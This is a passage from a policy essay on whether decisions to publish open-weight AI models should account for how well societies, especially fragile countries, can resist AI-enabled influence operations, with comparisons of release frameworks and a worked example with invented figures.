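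The NTIA wrote its advice under an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Later that year, Özcan and colleagues noted that a White House adviser wanted the United States to lead in open-weight AI. By August 2026, however, the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, according to Axios. Its interest in regulation followed the models' growing capability, and there is no sign that it was related to the country's defences against influence operations, many of which the administration had closed.

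Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers. Developers would open a model further only when they had credible evidence that they could control the risks in its context, while governments invested in public understanding and in institutions that can respond to misuse. This comes close to making resilience a condition for release, but they treat preparedness mainly as something to build alongside openness and don't say how much of it would justify moving a model up a tier.

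| Text | Treatment of political manipulation | Would a change in resilience alter the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues | Among the harms with their own red lines | Yes, in either direction, but reviewers have no scale |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Not tracked since April 2025 | No |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Listed, without risk tiers | Not by any stated rule |
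| Google DeepMind's framework | Exploratory threshold | Possibly; weaker defences would undermine a reason for moderate security |
| EU code of practice | Developers must always assess it | Only if the developer's own criteria include it |
| NTIA's advice of 2024 | Part of monitoring marginal risk | It might have, through evidence of growing harm |
| Özcan and colleagues | Part of the risk in context | Probably, but without a stated level |

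### The case for counting resilience

A fixed limit on capability will be wrong whenever defences change. A limit strict enough for a badly defended society denies everyone else the benefits of the models it blocks. If defences later improve, it keeps blocking models that have become acceptable. The limit can also become too loose, because a model that was harmless when platforms employed large teams to find fake accounts may do damage after they dismiss those teams.

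Taking resilience into account also gives people who want open models a reason to fund defences. If a developer knows it can release its model once platforms catch most test accounts, it has an interest in helping them do so. It would not have this incentive under a fixed limit, because better defences would not affect whether it could release the model.

Releasing a model may itself strengthen defences, but for influence operations nobody has shown that they are improving faster than the threat.

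### Who has to build the defences

Simons and colleagues warn that developers can use talk of resilience to pass responsibility to others. OpenAI's explanation for dropping persuasion shows how easily this can happen. Many of the problems do need a response from society, but that doesn't explain why a company should stop measuring how much its models add to them. Society would also find it easier to prepare with that information.

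If a developer overestimates a foreign election office's ability to counter influence operations, the developer suffers little of the resulting harm. Tse and colleagues do not settle who is responsible when somebody modifies an open model to do harm.

These are good reasons not to let developers rate resilience by themselves, but weaker reasons for ignoring it. A reviewer could count only defences that already exist and have passed a test, not ones the developer hopes others will build. Someone with no stake in the release could run the test.

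Özcan and colleagues say governments and public institutions should make most of the investment in resilience. That is sensible for schools and elections, since voters are unlikely to want an AI company running them. But a small country with no AI industry can't tax the developer whose model creates the extra work. It would be fairer for the developer to pay for the defences its release makes necessary, at least those it can provide without controlling them.

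Z.ai does something similar in cybersecurity by letting volunteer maintainers of open-source software use a GLM model to scan it for flaws. For influence operations, a developer could give fact-checkers free access before release and pay for tests in languages that platforms neglect. OpenAI points to its support for standards and laws on marking where content comes from, but such marks do little against operators who run open-weight models.

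### Countries that other countries' defences don't protect

Published weights work equally well in a country with strong defenses against influence operations, such as Denmark, and in one with few fact-checkers. A developer usually knows its own country best, and its government, journalists and critics are there too. It may therefore judge a release by how it would affect the society best able to cope.

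Countries can share some defences. A platform that learns to recognise accounts run by a new model can look for them everywhere, and a newsroom can copy detection software within minutes. Each country has to build other defences itself, such as an election authority that both main parties trust. A new government fighting an insurgency may not know anyone at the platforms who would answer its calls, and its citizens may be new to the internet. Progress in rich countries is therefore weak evidence that a release is safe elsewhere.

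Basing release decisions on the risk to the most fragile country would block almost every release, and people there may disagree with a foreign reviewer about which risk is worse. A teacher, for example, might accept some additional propaganda in return for the first good model in her own language. This is a reasonable objection, but it justifies asking people in those countries before deciding, rather than assuming that they would agree to the release.

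Money and early access could reduce the inequality between countries without giving anyone a veto over releases. They would work best for defences that can be transferred from one country to another, which excludes a trusted press, since no developer can create one in the months before a release.

### When defences weaken after a release

A developer can wait for resilience to improve before publishing a model, but it can't take the model back after release if resilience declines. The US State Department lost its office for countering foreign disinformation within months, and Slovakia's government replaced the country's trusted public broadcaster. A developer that had relied on either institution when it released a model could not have reversed the release.

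Relying on several defences doesn't remove the risk that they won't last. Suppose a release is acceptable only while three defences all work, and each has a 90% chance of surviving the next five years. If each survives or fails independently, the chance that all three survive is about 73%. In practice the chances are often linked, because a government that dislikes fact-checkers may also dislike independent election officials.

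Supporters of release can argue, with some justification, that a developer needs to worry about resilience only until operators have a better model, because the old one then adds little. But CopyCop was apparently still using Llama 3 more than a year after Meta published it, and the better model may be another open release whose developer relied on the same defences. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers periodically review the combined effect of successive releases.

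A sensible rule would be cautious about crediting defences that may not last. A reviewer could give full credit for paper ballots, which are hard to abolish quickly, and much less for a team whose funding ends next year. Signs that defences are weakening should count immediately.

### If the weights stay closed

Withholding weights also has a political drawback, because it leaves a few companies in control of capable models. OpenAI's ban on political campaigning, for example, applies to troll farms but also to small opposition parties that can't afford speechwriters. A ruling party with hundreds of staff needs the model less. A government can also press these companies to block its critics.

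Some supporters of open models conclude that restricting models endangers democracy more than releasing them openly. If they are right, a reviewer who withholds a model to protect elections could help give a few firms and governments more influence over those elections than any troll farm has.

Publishing weights spreads this power less widely than this argument implies. Tse and colleagues point out that running and modifying the largest open models takes considerable computing power and expertise, which concentrates misuse among well-resourced actors. The same requirements limit who can use these models to challenge the powerful. An opposition party may have to rent access to one from another company, and would then face many of the same problems as with a hosted model. The argument is stronger for smaller models that can run on an ordinary laptop.

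How much power a delayed release concentrates in the developer depends on how long the delay lasts and who has access in the meantime. A delay of a few months, with access for researchers, newsrooms and several competing hosts, leaves the developer with much less power than a permanent ban on open release. A reviewer should weigh this concentration of power, which grows with every month of delay, alongside the resilience of the receiving societies.

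### A reviewer's decision

Suppose a reviewer at a developer in a resilient country is assessing a new model. It can run convincing accounts for months in forty languages, while existing open models need constant supervision and work only in the most widely spoken languages. Three fragile countries whose languages are widely neglected will hold elections within a year.

In the invented example used earlier, publishing the weights would mislead an additional 250 people a year in the reviewer's own country and 4,800 in each of three fragile countries, or 14,650 altogether. A reviewer who considered only their own country would count less than 2% of these people, see a small problem and approve the release.

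The reviewer then has to estimate when operators could get an equivalent model elsewhere. If a rival publishes one after four months, the release is responsible for only a third of the yearly figure, about 4,900 people. But the rival's model may not cover the three neglected languages, and the release would then remain responsible for most of the harm.

The developer could host the model for six months before publishing it and give newsrooms, platforms and election officials in the fragile countries free access. Suppose this halved the share of operations that find an audience there. The table shows how many more people would be misled in the first year if the model were released than if it were not, with the same defences in both cases. It assumes that the developer stops operators from misusing the hosted version.

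| Decision | Rival publishes an equivalent after four months | No equivalent within the year |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | About 4,900 | 14,650 |
| Publish after six months, defences unchanged | 0 | 7,325 |
| Publish after six months, defences improved | 0 | 3,725 |
| Keep the model hosted | 0 | 0 |

A developer can take credit for improved defences only if defenders needed the published weights to achieve them, and in this example hosted access was enough. Before the release, 20 operations a year misled 9,600 people in each fragile country. With the better defences, 30 operations a year would mislead 7,200, but without the release there would have been only 20 operations, and the same defences would have held the figure to 4,800. The fall from 9,600 to 7,200 therefore doesn't show that the release made people safer.

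The table leaves out the benefits of publishing the weights, so keeping the model hosted will always look best. The reviewer has to ask what people in the fragile countries could do with the weights that they couldn't do with the hosted version. They might be able to handle confidential documents, work without a reliable internet connection, or adapt the model to a local dialect. A rival's equivalent model would also provide these benefits, so if one were available, people would lose less by waiting, but waiting would also prevent less harm.

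Under Tse and colleagues' framework, the model might be in the green zone at home and the yellow zone abroad. Since the developer can make only one release, the reviewer would have to treat the model as yellow everywhere and stage the release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not require the reviewer to assess the model's effect on elections, and a reviewer following the EU code might consider only European elections.

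On these figures, hosting the model first is the better choice. The reviewer should tie publication to a test, such as platforms catching most harmless trial accounts in all three languages, and should reconsider if a rival publishes an equivalent model. The reviewer also needs to set a date for revisiting the decision, because a developer that earns money from hosting could otherwise let the preparations drag on. If the developer is unwilling to pay for the tests, its claim to be waiting for the sake of the fragile countries is weak.

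The choice of partners could matter as much as the timing. If one of the three governments runs its own influence operations, early access would help it improve them. If that government also helped judge the test, it could make sure the test failed and so keep the model from its own critics. In that country, the reviewer would do better to work with independent newsrooms and election observers.
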